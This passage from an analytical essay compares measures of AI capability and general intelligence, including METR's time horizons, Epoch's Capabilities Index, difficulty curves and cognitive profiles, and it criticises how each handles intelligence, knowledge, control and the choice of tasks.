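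The measure can penalize flexibility as if it were a lack of control. An agent that deliberately alternates between two equally good routes gets a lower score than one that always takes the same route, because it is less predictable. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control makes an agent safer because it will stray into fewer pits. But an agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal, so on grids where it nearly always succeeds, the risk of falling is already small.

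Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply the idea of difficulty to ordinary benchmarks. They compare a capability with an athlete's best height in the high jump. If her best is two meters, you can predict that she will fail at three. A success rate of 85% doesn't help you predict this unless you also know how high the bar was. They therefore have a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how much each benchmark question demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory.

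Prunty and colleagues estimated profiles for six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields which capabilities their work required. The systems varied more across capabilities than across model families. To judge how well a system suits a job, the researchers weight each capability by its importance. But they don't check whether the system meets a minimum level in each, so its strengths can still hide a weakness that would make it useless for the job.

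### How long tasks take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by human working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the method. Researchers record how long experts need for tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which its chance of success falls to a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

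Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert two hours, 50% of those that take ten hours and 20% of those that take fifty. Its 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is two. The 50% horizon gives the position of the difficulty curve, and the gap between the two horizons shows how steep it is. A model with the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of eight hours would be far more dependable on tasks that take several hours.

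*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These are largely software tasks, and models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that models can do half of everything that takes a person 27 hours.

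Results were weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder when only an expert can judge how good an answer is.

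The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by about as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. If that factor also applies to the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

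Time horizons are also hard to measure for very capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of those tasks were long enough to challenge it, and for many of the long ones METR had only guessed how long people would need. The new tasks are partly a response to this.

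The time horizon mixes intelligence with knowledge. A task can take a person ten hours because it needs an original idea, or because she has to read a long manual that the model learned in training. The tools in the test mostly determine how much control the model has, so the horizon doesn't measure what the model could do with more access. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, but a measure based largely on software tasks gives only limited support for that idea.

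### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Such a scale has to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks together with the ability of the models, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and developers don't run every model on every benchmark. An average of percentages can therefore rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test, model B scores 60% on a hard one, and model C scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. C beats A and loses to B, so B is probably the most capable of the three, even though A has a higher percentage than B.

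In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. The points don't measure a percentage of human ability, and a model that scores 174 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 87.

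The single number hides some differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but three points ahead in software engineering, so a company choosing a model for programming by the overall score alone would have picked the weaker programmer.

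The index also can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Like METR, Epoch AI has much better evidence about some subjects than others. It analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Its index mixes intelligence and knowledge, as the benchmarks in it do, and how much control a model has depends on the tools each benchmark allows.

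### Choosing tasks as a choice of values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having, and that this is a political and ethical decision as well as a technical one. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do for their families and friends.

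They also criticize "Levels of AGI" for excluding physical tasks, which they say are no harder to test than mental ones. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for instance, requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues defend the exclusion by noting that most definitions concern mental tasks and that robots lag behind other AI systems. But machines being bad at something is a poor reason to leave it out of a test of general ability.

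The weights given to different tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on office work and 0.2 on physical work, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher average if physical work counts for less than 37.5% of the total, and the second does if it counts for more. No experiment can determine the right weight. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that "human-level" intelligence has no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed allowance of resources.

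In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say openly that they drew their benchmark's 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect the best models to have the greatest effect, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for finding out where expensive models will pay off, but it would be an odd way to define general intelligence.

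The criticism doesn't make the results arbitrary, because once people have agreed on tasks and weights, whether a system passes is a question of fact. But it matters who chooses the tasks and weights, and who can change them later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that "Levels of AGI" has no settled procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks, which leaves those decisions with the laboratory that wrote it and also builds some of the systems being tested.

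### How the measures treat the three factors

None of these measures compares intelligence while holding knowledge equal, as Luuk's definition requires. ARC-AGI comes closer by using puzzles that need little learned knowledge. Several measures hold control roughly fixed, usually by giving every system the same test with the same tools.

| Measure | Quantity scored | Method of combining scores | Intelligence and knowledge | Control in Luuk's sense |
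|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Rank among skilled adults | Level reached on most tasks | Mixed | Physical tasks left out; autonomy rated separately; tools undecided |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of domains; effect on the environment | Separate scales | Mixed | Varied, as part of efficacy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of an educated adult | Arithmetic mean | Partly separate, then mixed in the total | Mostly left out |
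| Fourati | The same ten abilities | Average of generalized means | Partly separate, then mixed in the total | Mostly left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | Rank among adults in ten faculties | Profile with no total | Partly separate | Same tools for people and system; varies between systems |
| Burden and Hernández-Orallo | Success at each difficulty; predictability | Area and steepness of a curve | Mixed | Fixed in their example |
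| METR's time horizon | Human time for tasks a model completes half the time | One point on a fitted curve | Mixed | Mostly fixed by the test |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks | One common scale | Mixed | Depends on each benchmark |
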